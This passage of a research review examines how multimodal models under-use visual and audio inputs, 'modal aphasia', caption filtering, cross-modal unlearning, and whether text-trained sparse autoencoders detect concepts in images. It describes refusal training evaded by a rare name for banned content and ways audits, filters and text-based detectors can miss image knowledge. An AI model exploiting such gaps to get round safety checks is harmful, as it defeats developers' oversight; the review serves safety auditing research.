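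Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compose and Fuse*, tested the effect of changing attention in Qwen2.5-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts text, images and audio. Raising the softmax temperature in the first four layers, which spreads attention more evenly across tokens, significantly improved the model's accuracy on reasoning problems. The same change in the middle or late layers had little effect. So attention can affect how well a model combines its modalities, but the late layers, where the most striking MDI figures come from, may be the wrong place to look for this effect.

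### What the encoder holds and what the model answers

A stronger test of under-use gives the same task to the encoder alone and to the full model. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) connected each of four pretrained image encoders to the language model Vicuna through a trained projector. They kept the encoders frozen, so the full model received exactly the features they tested separately.

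Many of the tasks need very little machinery to solve from those features. In the matching tasks, one picture has a marked point and a second picture has four candidates. Fu and colleagues compared the encoder's vector at the marked point with its vectors at the four candidates and picked the most similar, with no training at all. Only the depth task, judging which of two objects is nearer, required them to train an extra component. They then put each task to the full model as a multiple-choice question, once with the images and once with a blank input. These are the results for DINOv2, the encoder that did best on five of the six tasks:

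| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is nearer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match the same point in two views | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match the art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the picture of a different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |
| Match the same part of two objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |

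The full model did far worse than its encoder on every task. On several tasks, it did no better than when given a blank image, and its pattern of answers looked much the same with and without the image. Fu and colleagues found similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose encoders had been trained as part of the full model.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the full model. The encoder test used the locations of the marked points directly, whereas the full model had to find the marks in the picture, read their labels and interpret the question. Those extra steps could explain some of the gap. The full model still fails to use available information, though perhaps for a more mundane reason than the table suggests.

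Fu and colleagues repeated the encoder-style tests on the image tokens at each later stage to find where the information stopped being useful. The features still supported the tasks after the projector and through most of the language model, with the sharpest drops in the final layer. Tuning the prompt barely helped. They then trained the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model produced the largest gains on most tasks and the largest reduction in its tendency to answer as if it had received no image. The weak point may differ between systems, since GLM-5.2 improved greatly on a similar matching task when only its projector was trained further.

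*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* locates the loss somewhat earlier, finding that information about object outlines builds up over the first two thirds of the language model and then falls steeply. A late fall at the image tokens could be harmless if the model had already moved the information it needed elsewhere, so these measurements don't show how much the loss affects the answer.

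Takishita, Gala and colleagues conclude in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* that a strong language model can also make up for weak visual features by enriching them. They selectively disabled attention in three models built on CLIP, a widely used image encoder with known weaknesses. The same language model can therefore improve the visual information it receives on one task and fail to use it on another.

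### Changing the information inside the model

A probe can find information in a model's internal activity that the model never uses, so finding it doesn't prove that it could have changed the answer. Zou and Marttinen (2026) addressed this in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* by strengthening the information directly.

Zou and Marttinen asked eleven open models which of two objects was closer to the camera. In ordinary photographs the nearer object tends to be lower in the frame, and this held for 76.3% of the pairs with a clear difference in vertical position. They then rendered scenes that broke this pattern. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly only 42.8% of the time there, worse than guessing.

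They then averaged the model's internal vectors over the tokens covering each object, giving c_A and c_B, and used a probe to find a direction v that separates near from far:

z = v · (c_A − c_B)

A positive z means that object A is nearer. The sign of z identified the nearer object correctly in 99.0% of the misleading scenes, including most of those the model got wrong. On photographs, its accuracy fell from 82.6% to 40.3% when a grey image replaced the picture, so it depended on the image and not only on typical distances for familiar objects.

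The intervention pushed A's tokens along v and B's tokens against it if z was positive, and did the reverse if z was negative. This amplifies whatever depth order the model has already represented and doesn't require the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4% on the misleading scenes, and from 50.2% to 90.8% on those where size was misleading instead. The depth information was therefore present and able to change the answer, but normally too weak to override the misleading cue.

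The effect was much smaller elsewhere. On misleading photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B improved only from 75.0% to 80.6%. Gemma-4-12B went from 34.0% to 37.6% on the rendered scenes and got slightly worse on photographs. Strengthening one direction in the model's activity therefore does not work for every model and type of image. Where it fails, the model may use depth in some other form or hardly use it at all.

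The competing evidence was the object's position in the picture, so the model relied on one piece of visual information over another. This is not text dominance, and an audit that measured only the balance between text and images would miss it.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses altered images, similar to the five-legged dog, in which the correct count differs from the familiar one, and trains a probe at every layer to read the count. When a Qwen model gave the familiar number, the probe had often assigned the correct number a probability above 50% at some middle layer before the familiar number overtook it. This happened in 49.8% of such cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one. In those cases, the model seems to have registered the correct count and then overrode it with prior knowledge.

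In the remaining cases, the model may have miscounted from the start, but a failed probe is weak evidence of that. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) acknowledges that its own probes of image encoders, which averaged features over the whole image, recovered little information, but that the information may still be there.

Some under-use is easy to reduce without retraining. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used attention in a model's deep layers to find the image regions that held the evidence, then masked the input to highlight them. This improved accuracy across the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. The models had apparently located the evidence already, so the encoder is less likely to have caused their original errors.

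### Inputs that contradict each other

Researchers can also study closed models by giving them conflicting inputs and checking which one the answer matches. Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) built a test called MMA-Bench in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, using 658 short videos in which a visible object makes the sound. They made a second copy of each video with the wrong soundtrack, such as a church bell with a barking dog. For every video, they asked one question about the picture and one about the sound.

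The four models failed in different ways. When the soundtrack was wrong, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VideoLLaMA2 lost roughly 15 to 25 points of accuracy on both questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and PandaGPT answered the visual question about as well as before, but their accuracy on the sound question fell to between 1% and 4%. Chen and colleagues conclude that these two relied almost entirely on the picture.

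Their high scores on ordinary videos were misleading for the same reason. When Chen and colleagues replaced the soundtrack with silence, Gemini still answered 59.2% of the sound questions "correctly" and Qwen 46.6%, presumably by guessing the sound from the picture. A test that uses only matching sound and video would therefore overstate how much the models rely on what they hear.

Text interfered with the models' use of both images and audio. A false caption as short as "Vehicle" reduced every model's accuracy, and for Qwen and PandaGPT it did so more than a wrong soundtrack. The questions asked specifically about the picture or the sound, so the models had less reason to follow the caption than when a user supplies useful context. Adding 10,000 irrelevant, random text tokens also cut accuracy by about 15 to 20 points in the three models that could accept a prompt that long.

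Most of the models also got worse at identifying sounds when Chen and colleagues blacked out the video and left only the audio, so some of their errors may come from having learned audio badly rather than from under-using it. But further training on matched and mismatched videos made models better at following the modality the question asked about, which suggests that part of the problem is selecting the right evidence.

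Models do not always follow the text in such conflicts. In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues used small logic puzzles in which text, a diagram and a recording each supported a different answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed each modality. Rows add up to slightly less than 100 because models sometimes chose a fourth option, which was always wrong.

| Model | Image | Audio | Text |
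|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 49.0 | 14.9 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 17.2 | 44.6 | 37.6 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 22.6 | 27.2 | 49.0 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 31.9 | 19.1 | 46.1 |

Only two of the four models favored text, and a model did not necessarily favor the modality it handled best. In a separate test with the facts in a single modality, Baichuan solved 94.8% of puzzles from text and 60.2% from images, yet it followed the image most often when the two disagreed. An auditor can't infer which modality a model will follow from its accuracy on each one.

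The models also struggled when the modalities agreed but each supplied only part of the answer. Average accuracy was 52.0% when three necessary facts were split between text, image and audio, compared with 73.2% when all three were in images, usually the weakest modality. The models could identify the individual facts almost perfectly but had trouble recognising and using them in one step. On a simpler version of the puzzles, with one relevant fact among distractors, accuracy improved substantially when Wang, Hou and colleagues asked models to list the facts first and then reason about them.

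### The same question in different forms

Conflicting inputs show which modality a model prefers. Researchers can test how well it handles each one by presenting the same content in different forms. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,220 multiple-choice questions, each in six versions that vary whether the question material and the answer options appear as text, images or audio. A question about a barking dog might use a photograph, a recording or the words "dog barking".

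Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model they tested, scored 88.6% when it had to match visual material to written options and 71.0% when it had to match audio to written options. People scored 95.6% and 92.4%. To summarise such gaps, Wang, Liu and colleagues add up the change in accuracy when one modality replaces another in the question and when it does so in the options. For audio in place of text, this gives

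(visual → audio − visual → text) + (audio → visual − text → visual) = (60.8 − 88.6) + (58.9 − 79.8) = −48.7

where the arrow runs from the question material to the options. The score sums two gaps, so the average loss was about 24 points. The same calculation for images in place of text gives −15.7, an average of about 8 points. For human participants the audio figure is −9.5, so people found audio harder too, but by a much smaller margin.

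These results don't show whether the models learned poor audio features, perhaps because of modality competition, or learned good ones but failed to connect them to the answer options. The errors on non-speech sounds seem partly due to training data, since models with encoders trained mostly on speech did much worse on environmental noises. A version of the test with both sound and images gives clearer evidence of a problem with use. Adding sound lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 85.2% with images alone to 79.8%. The newer Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about one point from the combination. Both models are now old, and the gap for audio may have narrowed since.

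### The strongest current models

Nearly all the evidence that a model has encoded something and then failed to use it comes from open models. The attention measurements cover models with up to 72 billion parameters, the depth interventions up to 38 billion, and *Compose and Fuse* up to 8 billion. These methods require access to a model's internals, which the leading companies do not give outside researchers, so for the strongest systems those researchers can mostly observe only the answers.

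Those answers still show some of the same symptoms. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on rendered scenes where the flat image suggests the wrong answer. In one, a cube near the camera spans 132 pixels and a gap farther away spans 60, but in the 3D scene the cube is narrower than the gap and would fit through it. All three models answered that it would not.

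Across five such relations, the models were 18 to 37 percentage points more accurate when the flat image suggested the right answer than when it suggested the wrong one. The difference was 7 to 29 points after excluding two relations whose misleading items were also harder for other reasons. These figures are for low reasoning effort. More reasoning narrowed but did not close the gap on the fitting questions for Claude and GPT-5.5. When Dan supplied the ground coordinates and a definition of each relation as text, the same models scored 99% to 100%, so they could reason about the layout when it was described to them.

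It is less clear whether these models fail to encode the layout or encode it without using it. In two open Qwen3-VL models, Dan recovered each object's ground position from the language model's internal states with a simple probe. But when the models drew the scene from above, its depth relative to its width was only a quarter to a third of the true value. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini may have the same problem, but nobody has published an equivalent probe of them.

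*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests the reliability of current models more broadly, using 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. Each family is built around an original question that at least one of five recent models got wrong at least once in four attempts.

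The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated attempts and on all the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the models, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks.

The 73% figure is a share of errors, not an error rate, and it depends on how many visual questions the benchmark contains. The benchmark is also a poor guide to everyday error rates because its questions were selected from those that models had failed. A wrong count of coffee mugs doesn't show whether the encoder missed the steam or the language model ignored it. Extra reasoning had limited benefit, which could be because the model failed to extract the detail from the image or because it reasoned at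 length from the wrong cue.

How well a model uses images depends heavily on what it has to see, and questions that are easy for people can be much harder for models than these scores imply. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions that people can solve by looking, the best of eight models answered only 65.6% correctly within three attempts. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered classic visual illusions so that the correct answer changed, and found that many models kept giving the old one.

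Unreliable vision offers little protection against harmful images. It lowers u, the model's chance of acting on a harmful image, but an attacker who can retry doesn't need the model to read images consistently. The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* all solved every family of questions at least once when Kelly and colleagues allowed four attempts.

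## Knowledge a model can draw but not describe

In the tests described so far, a model had to use a picture or recording it was given. A unified model also stores visual knowledge in its weights because it has learned to generate images. Modal aphasia is the failure to describe this stored knowledge in words when the model can draw it. Aerni and colleagues named it after aphasia, the human inability to produce or understand language.

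Testing a model for modal aphasia takes two separate requests, one for a picture of a named thing and one for a written description. The model has modal aphasia for that thing if the picture is much more accurate than the description. Poor perception can't be the cause, because the model receives no image to misread. Ordinary hallucination is different too. A model that never learned what a film poster looks like may invent the details, but it will also draw the poster wrong. An accurate drawing shows that the information is somewhere in the system.

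### Nine film posters

Aerni and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and to describe them in new conversations. They chose posters because websites often show them but rarely describe them in detail. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a checklist for each poster and graded the drawing and the description against it. The researchers repeated the grading three times and corrected it by hand.

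The descriptions failed about 45% of the checklist items and the images about 6%. On the poster for the second Harry Potter film, Harry holds a sword. ChatGPT-5's description gave him a wand and added Dumbledore, Snape and Draco Malfoy, none of whom is on the poster. Its drawing added none of them and failed one of 17 items.

The checklists were somewhat biased against the descriptions. The graders added items such as "Dumbledore should not be present" after finding invented details, nearly all of which were in the descriptions. But the gap remains without these items. In one grading run, the descriptions failed 43 of the remaining 122 items (35%) and the images failed 6 (5%).

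A bigger limitation is that nobody outside OpenAI knows how ChatGPT-5 was built. If it sends requests to a separate image generator, that generator may store the posters, and the text model's failure to describe them would be unsurprising. Aerni and colleagues think text and images probably share a representation, since ChatGPT-5 can edit its images accurately over several messages, but they could not check. Their evidence from commercial models also comes only from ChatGPT-5, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Grok could not reproduce the posters and so could not be used to test for modal aphasia.

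### Invented faces and patterns

Aerni and colleagues trained two open unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, on invented material so that they could control what the models learned. The first set had 600 synthetic portraits, one for every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessories, each with a made-up person's name. After training, the models drew the right features when given a name. But when asked multiple-choice questions about those features, such as the person's eye colour, they did little better than guessing, which would average about 20% across the four features.

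The second set had 840 abstract images, each combining a shape, a position, a background colour and a pattern. Each attribute value, such as a particular shape or colour, had its own nonsense word. The models trained on 80% of the combinations could also draw most of the rest, so they had learned what individual words meant rather than just memorising whole pictures. They still could not say what the words meant. Janus-Pro put the shape in the correct position in about 97% of its images, but when asked which position a word referred to, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. It named shapes correctly about 23% of the time, against 14% for guessing.

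The evidence from Harmon is weaker because the model often did poorly on simple text questions unrelated to the new material. Aerni and colleagues discarded its unreadable answers instead of marking them wrong, which, if anything, made its descriptions look better than they were.

In both sets, training changed only the language backbone, which also generates the model's text answers. The components that encode and decode images stayed fixed. The backbone must therefore hold the link between a name and a face, even though it failed to express that link in text. This rules out the explanation left open for ChatGPT-5, that a separate image component had memorised everything.

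The problem may not be specific to images. In the training examples, the models only produced pictures, so they had no practice answering questions about the new names. Text-only language models have a similar weakness, called the reversal curse. After learning that A is B, they often can't say that B is A. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* suggests that this happens because transformers represent the same concept inconsistently in different roles. Modal aphasia could be another case of this inconsistency, perhaps with different internal directions for drawing a concept and for describing it.

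### Tests on newer models

The closest replication so far is *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers taught three newer unified models 350 invented facts, such as the number on a fictional player's jersey. Each fact appeared in about 25 training images but never in the captions. They also trained the models on 10,000 unrelated text questions to make failures caused by an unfamiliar answer format less likely.

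The models drew 31% to 61% of the facts correctly but correctly answered only 9% to 20% of the text questions, where guessing would score about 16%. SenseNova-U1 drew the right jersey number 88% of the time but never gave it in text. The three models represent images in quite different ways, so the gap does not depend on one design. However, the comparison favoured drawing, because Li and colleagues reused training prompts for the images but asked new text questions.

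They also found that the gap can shrink. For half of the facts, they added text questions with answers, as well as examples in which the model drew the object, looked at its own drawing and then answered, all in one response. They then tested the other half, which the models had still seen only in images:

| Model | Text answers before the added training | Text answers after it | After it, when allowed to draw first |
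|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 8.9% | 17.1% | 20.6% |
| GLM-Omni | 14.6% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 20.0% | 28.6% | 34.9% |

The extra training helped with some kinds of fact and not others. SenseNova-U1 now correctly identified the larger of two fictional countries 96% of the time and the shape of a badge 84% of the time, but all three models still scored zero on jersey numbers and book titles when they answered directly. The gains are good evidence against treating modal aphasia as a fixed property of unified models, as Aerni and colleagues tend to do.

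Letting the models draw before answering raised their scores on jersey numbers from zero to 4%, 36% and 20%. Aerni and colleagues had suggested that models might need to visualise a concept before describing it. Telling ChatGPT-5 to visualise a poster did not help, but the model could not generate an image as part of its reasoning.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* gives another reason to think the knowledge is present but hard to reach. The researchers trained models on simple computer-generated scenes, removing a colour or shape from all the captions and questions but leaving it in the image-generation data. Even when shown a picture, the models answered questions about that colour or shape no better than models that had never encountered it. But when the researchers put the missing examples back, models that had already learned to draw the colour or shape learned to answer questions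 about it faster.

*UMM-JEPA (2026)* notes that learning to understand images tends to help models generate them, but more training on generation does not reliably improve understanding. *OmniTaskonomy (2026)* studies the exceptions by mapping which generation tasks improve which kinds of understanding.

### What questions in words can miss

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model has learned to produce some kind of harmful image, and only asks it to describe what the image would show. The model replies, "I don't know." That answer may be correct in that the model can't retrieve the information in text, but it is weak evidence about what the model can draw.

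Li and colleagues' results give a sense of how much such an auditor might miss. After the added training, they tested each of 175 facts both ways. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Facts drawn correctly | Of these, also answered in text | Not answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseNova-U1 | 100 | 44 | 56 |
| GLM-Omni | 80 | 25 | 55 |
| BAGEL | 46 | 15 | 31 |

In every case, text questions missed more than half of what the model could draw, and some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. In the earlier formula, SenseNova-U1 has u = 100/175 = 0.57 and m = 56/100 = 0.56, so exposure is 0.32. The researchers used harmless facts that they had deliberately kept out of the captions, so the figures for harmful concepts could be quite different.

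Auditors can test for this knowledge by asking the model for pictures as well as descriptions, and checking the results. But a failed drawing still doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept, since it may know the concept by a name the auditor hasn't thought of.

Some visual memories don't show up in a model's answers. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, trained Gemma 3 to name people in photographs that also had an irrelevant number printed on them. Asking the model for the numbers almost never worked. But its prediction error allowed them to distinguish photos with the right number from photos with a wrong one moderately well, with an AUC of about 0.70. The model had retained some trace of the numbers, although its task didn't require it to.

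### Filtering training images by caption

For example, a developer who doesn't want a model to generate nudity might remove every training image whose caption mentions it. Aerni and colleagues point out that this leaves in any explicit image with an uninformative caption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset contains 10,000 explicit images and 95% have captions that mention nudity. The filter removes 9,500, and the model still trains on the other 500.

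The remaining images may be enough to learn from. Li and colleagues' models learned many of their facts from about 25 images each, even though the captions never stated them. Those models were fine-tuned on a small dataset, and a few hundred images might have less effect among the billions used to train a large model. But if the developer tested the model by asking about the concept in words, they could easily conclude that it hadn't learned the concept when it had, because modal aphasia could hide what it learned from the images the filter missed.

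Filtering works better when the labels are complete. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, the researchers also filtered by keyword, but for most concepts they could check the results against the exact contents of each computer-generated scene. When they removed a colour or shape from the image-generation data this way, the models' ability to draw it fell to the level of models that had never seen it. Sizes, counts and spatial relations were harder to remove, because the models could partly work out how to draw them from questions and captions about other images. Real photographs don't come with a full list of their contents, so a developer would need a filter that examines the images themselves.

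### Refusal under a different name

Aerni and colleagues also tested whether modal aphasia could weaken a safeguard. They used images of feet as a harmless stand-in for banned content and trained Janus-Pro, using text alone, to refuse requests for them. The resulting models refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary name but only 24% of those that used a rare name, which an earlier stage of training had linked to the same images. When tested on image generation alone, the models could still draw feet.

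The 24% is an average over three training runs with very different results. Two of the models never refused the rare name, so the third must have refused it roughly 70% of the time. The developer in this scenario doesn't know the rare name exists, so they couldn't tell which kind of model they had.

Aerni and colleagues interpret the result as a gap between modalities, in which the model learned to refuse the concept in text while the concept stayed accessible in images. However, both requests were written in text and asked for an image. They differed only in wording, so refusal training may simply have failed to generalise from one name to another.

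There is good evidence that changes in wording can have an effect this large. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, changed facts inside unified models by editing their weights. The edits were about 70% less effective in text when the prompt's wording differed from that used to make them. The refusal test's drop from 89% to 24% is a similar relative fall, at 73%. Editing a fact differs from training a refusal, but the comparison shows that a second modality isn't needed to explain a fall this large.

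Wen and colleagues found a related failure. They taught a model to name people from written descriptions and, separately, to give each named person's favourite number. The model did both almost perfectly, but when it had to go straight from a description to a number, it was right only 11% of the time. Refusing the rare name might require a similar chain, from name to concept to refusal.

Modality may still have played a part, because the model had learned the rare name only by drawing. A useful control, which the case study lacks, would be to teach a second model the same name in writing and then repeat the refusal training. If that model refused the rare name nearly as often as the ordinary one, modal aphasia would probably explain the original failure; otherwise, narrow wording would be the better explanation. The models' continuing ability to draw feet doesn't show which explanation is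 right, since refusal training teaches a model when to decline and needn't remove any knowledge.

The developer faces the gap either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Refusal training with many more names might fix a wording problem, whereas modal aphasia would need training that also involves images. A classifier that checks the generated images would help in both cases because it doesn't depend on the name in the request.

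### Unlearning and editing across modalities

A developer can try to remove knowledge from a model, called unlearning, instead of teaching the model to refuse. If text and images share knowledge, unlearning something in text should also affect how the model handles images. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment (2024)* raised this possibility for models that read images and reply in text. Unlearning on text alone substantially reduced harmful replies to requests containing images.

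Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested whether unlearning in text carries over to images, and the reverse, on three models of this kind. After unlearning in text, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful replies to only 0.4% of harmful image inputs. After unlearning on images, it still gave harmful replies to 13.9% of harmful text inputs. Despite the strong transfer from text to images, Balaji and colleagues warn that the unlearning was shallow and may have changed the model's visible behaviour more than its underlying knowledge. They also report that unlearning both modalities together works better than unlearning one. An earlier benchmark, *CLEAR (2024)*, had examined whether unlearning one modality is enough.

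Wen and colleagues' results suggest that the direction of transfer matters. They taught Gemma 3 the names of 100 invented people, either from photographs or from written descriptions, and tested it on both. A model trained on descriptions recognised about 35% of the people in photographs, while one trained on photographs recognised 62% to 68% from descriptions. Larger models remembered more overall but were no better at transferring what they had learned between modalities.

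They then retrained the models with the wrong names, as a simple form of unlearning. When they retrained a model in the modality where it had first learned the names, it forgot them about equally in both modalities. When they used the other modality, it forgot them mostly in that one. For example, a model that had learned the names from photographs could still recognise most of the people in photographs after it was retrained with the wrong names for their descriptions.

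This could also explain the results for LLaVA. Its harmful knowledge probably came mostly from text, so unlearning on text worked for both modalities, and unlearning on images worked less well. If so, text-based unlearning should be least reliable for concepts that a model learned mainly from images, including any that a caption filter missed.

None of these unlearning studies tested whether a model could still draw what it had unlearned, because their models only produce text. Gao and colleagues came closer to testing this, although they changed facts instead of removing them. They edited the text side of three unified models, for example to make apples blue, and then asked for pictures without mentioning the change. In OmniGen2, one method changed the text answer for 92% of facts about relations, such as a person's occupation, but only 13% of the images showed the change. Across all types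 of fact, the change appeared in at most 18.5% of images for any model and method.

The text test was easier to pass because it checked only the first token of the answer, whereas the image had to show the new fact clearly enough for another model to recognise it. But the edits also seem not to have carried over well to the image generator. In Ovis-U1, an edit barely changed the signal the language model passed to the generator. Asking the edited model to write out the relevant fact before drawing made the change in that signal more than eight times larger and, with the best editing method, raised the share of correct images from 9.7% to 28.3%.

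## Whether text-based sparse autoencoders can read images

If a concept such as a weapon produces a recognisable pattern in a model's internal activity, an auditor with access to that activity can look for the pattern directly instead of relying on what the model draws or describes. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide long lists of labelled patterns, but researchers trained many of the available SAEs on text alone. These SAEs can help with pictures only if the model represents a picture of a thing in much the same way as the words for it.

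### How an autoencoder finds and labels features

An SAE turns a vector x of internal activity into a list of feature strengths f, usually 10 to 100 times as long, and then rebuilds x as W₂f + b₂. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, so W₂f is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. In an invented example, the vector for "puppy" is rebuilt as 2 × "dog" plus 1.5 × "young animal".

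Training adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = ‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, keeps the number of active features small. A common variant, Top-K, drops the second term and keeps only the K largest values in f.

Researchers label a feature by collecting the passages of text where it is most active and asking a language model what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts many of these labels. Reading an image with these labels can fail because the relevant feature stays inactive, or because a feature activates for a visual reason that its label, written from text, doesn't describe.

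### Separate regions and separate features

Models such as CLIP offer the simplest way to compare images with text. They turn a whole image or caption into one vector and learn to give matching pairs similar vectors. Even so, images and text occupy separate regions of the vector space, a separation called the modality gap. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su et al., 2025) found that two unrelated images in CLIP or SigLIP tend to have more similar vectors than an image and a piece of text.

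They trained SAEs on 600,000 image and text vectors from each of four models (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2) and gave every feature a modality score:

modality score = average strength on images / (average strength on images + average strength on text)

A feature that responds only to images scores 1, and one that responds only to text scores 0. Most features scored close to 0 or 1, and these accounted for almost all of the total activity. Researchers call it a modality split when a concept activates different features depending on whether it appears as an image or as text.

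Despite this split, some image and text features are related. Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for pairs of features that point in similar directions and are often active on a matching picture and caption. An image feature for surfboards, for example, was linked to a cluster of text features for related descriptions. Some features responded almost entirely to images or almost entirely to text, even though their directions barely distinguished the two. The researchers attribute this to the step that keeps only the strongest features. If captions tend to score slightly higher than pictures on a feature, that step can make the feature active much more often for captions.

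Papadimitriou and colleagues retrained an SAE on the same SigLIP2 vectors from five random starting points. The 512 most active features were very similar each time, with an average similarity of 0.92, but the average across all 4,096 features was only 0.16. The unstable features were rare ones, such as those for yaks or Valentine's Day hearts. Many harmful concepts are presumably also rare in ordinary captioned photographs, so an auditor who finds a useful feature for detecting harm in one SAE may not find it in another trained on the same data.

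### One concept in two directions

A modality split could be a quirk of how SAEs select features, or it could reflect a real difference in how the model represents pictures and words. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue for a real difference. They write the vectors for a picture and its caption as

picture = Σ zᵢφᵢ and caption = Σ zᵢψᵢ

where zᵢ is how strongly concept i is present, φᵢ is its direction in images and ψᵢ is its direction in text. Earlier methods for lining up image and text features had assumed that φᵢ and ψᵢ were the same. Lee, Kwon and colleagues call any difference between them cross-modal feature heterogeneity.

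To measure it, they trained one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors. They then ran matching pictures and captions through both and calculated how strongly each image feature's activity correlated with each text feature's. A high correlation suggests that two features represent the same concept. They also calculated the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) for each pair.

They did this for CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. Pairs with higher correlations tended to be closer together, but even those with correlations of 0.8 or more did not cluster near zero distance. In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature that both responded to baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, which corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees. A pair that responded to police officers had a distance of 0.50.

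Some of this distance could be estimation error, because the two directions come from separately trained SAEs. The retraining results from Papadimitriou and colleagues give a rough idea of how large that error is. A similarity of 0.92 is a distance of 0.08, so error alone probably can't explain a distance of 0.42 for a common feature, though it might for a rare one.

A distance of 0.42 is large enough to cause misses. Suppose an auditor uses the text direction for baseball as a detector, with a threshold of 0.7 that was checked only on text. A caption that contains the concept at strength 1 scores 1 and is flagged. A picture that contains it at the same strength scores only 1 − 0.42 = 0.58, so the detector misses it. The concept would have to be about 20% stronger in the picture to reach the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 would catch the picture, but it would also flag text in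 which baseball is only weakly present. A real SAE score also depends on biases and on whatever else is in the picture. Still, the same problem can affect any detector that consists of a single direction learned from text, including a refusal direction, which separates the requests a model refuses from those it accepts.

An SAE trained on both modalities could avoid this by learning one direction halfway between the two. Pictures and captions would then both score 0.89 and pass the threshold. But because neither lies exactly along the shared direction, the SAE would lose 21% of each vector's squared length when rebuilding it, while an SAE with two separate directions would lose nothing. Lee, Kwon and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Corollary 1. If an SAE has at least twice as many features as there are concepts, and each input contains very few concepts, then giving every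 image direction and every text direction its own feature minimises the reconstruction error, apart from a negligible remainder. Training an SAE to reconstruct its inputs accurately therefore encourages the modality split.

A smaller SAE has to merge some directions, but this isn't a reliable fix. The theory predicts that it will tend to merge directions at small angles to each other, and these may belong to different concepts.

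### Image tokens inside a language model

Inside an assistant's language model, a picture is a sequence of tokens whose vectors can change at every layer. These are not the vectors that CLIP produces, so a distance measured in CLIP is weak evidence about the distance inside the language model. Lee, Kwon and colleagues leave such models to future work.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested text SAEs on image tokens in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. They connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and trained only the projector between them. Because the language model never changed, they could still use SAEs that Google had already trained on its text activity. At each layer, they measured how accurately the SAE rebuilt the image tokens and how many features it needed. For each picture, they also took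 the three strongest features, excluding very common ones, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their labels matched something in the picture.

In the early layers, the SAEs reconstructed image tokens poorly, used too many features and rarely produced a fitting label. All three measures improved with depth and levelled off around layer 18 of 26. An auditor of this model could get some use out of a text SAE on images, but only in the later layers.

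Some language models may not have such a layer. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same late improvement in Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, however, image tokens never fit the text features. Reconstruction error stayed high throughout the network, too many features were active, and the labels rarely matched the picture.

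Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, give good reason to doubt that early image tokens, or all image tokens in LLaMA, have little in common with text. They ran about three million image captions through a language model and stored the vectors of individual words in context, at several layers. They could then look up the stored words most similar to any image token. One patch of a building, for instance, was closest to the word "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories.

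GPT-5 judged that 68% of image tokens, averaged over 15 models and all tested layers, had at least one fitting word among the five closest. An older method, which compares tokens with the model's output vocabulary, found a fitting word for only 24%. The standard for a fitting word was fairly loose, since words for related ideas or for things elsewhere in the picture also counted. Among off-the-shelf models, results ranged from 86% for Molmo-7B to about a third for two models with more than 30 billion parameters.

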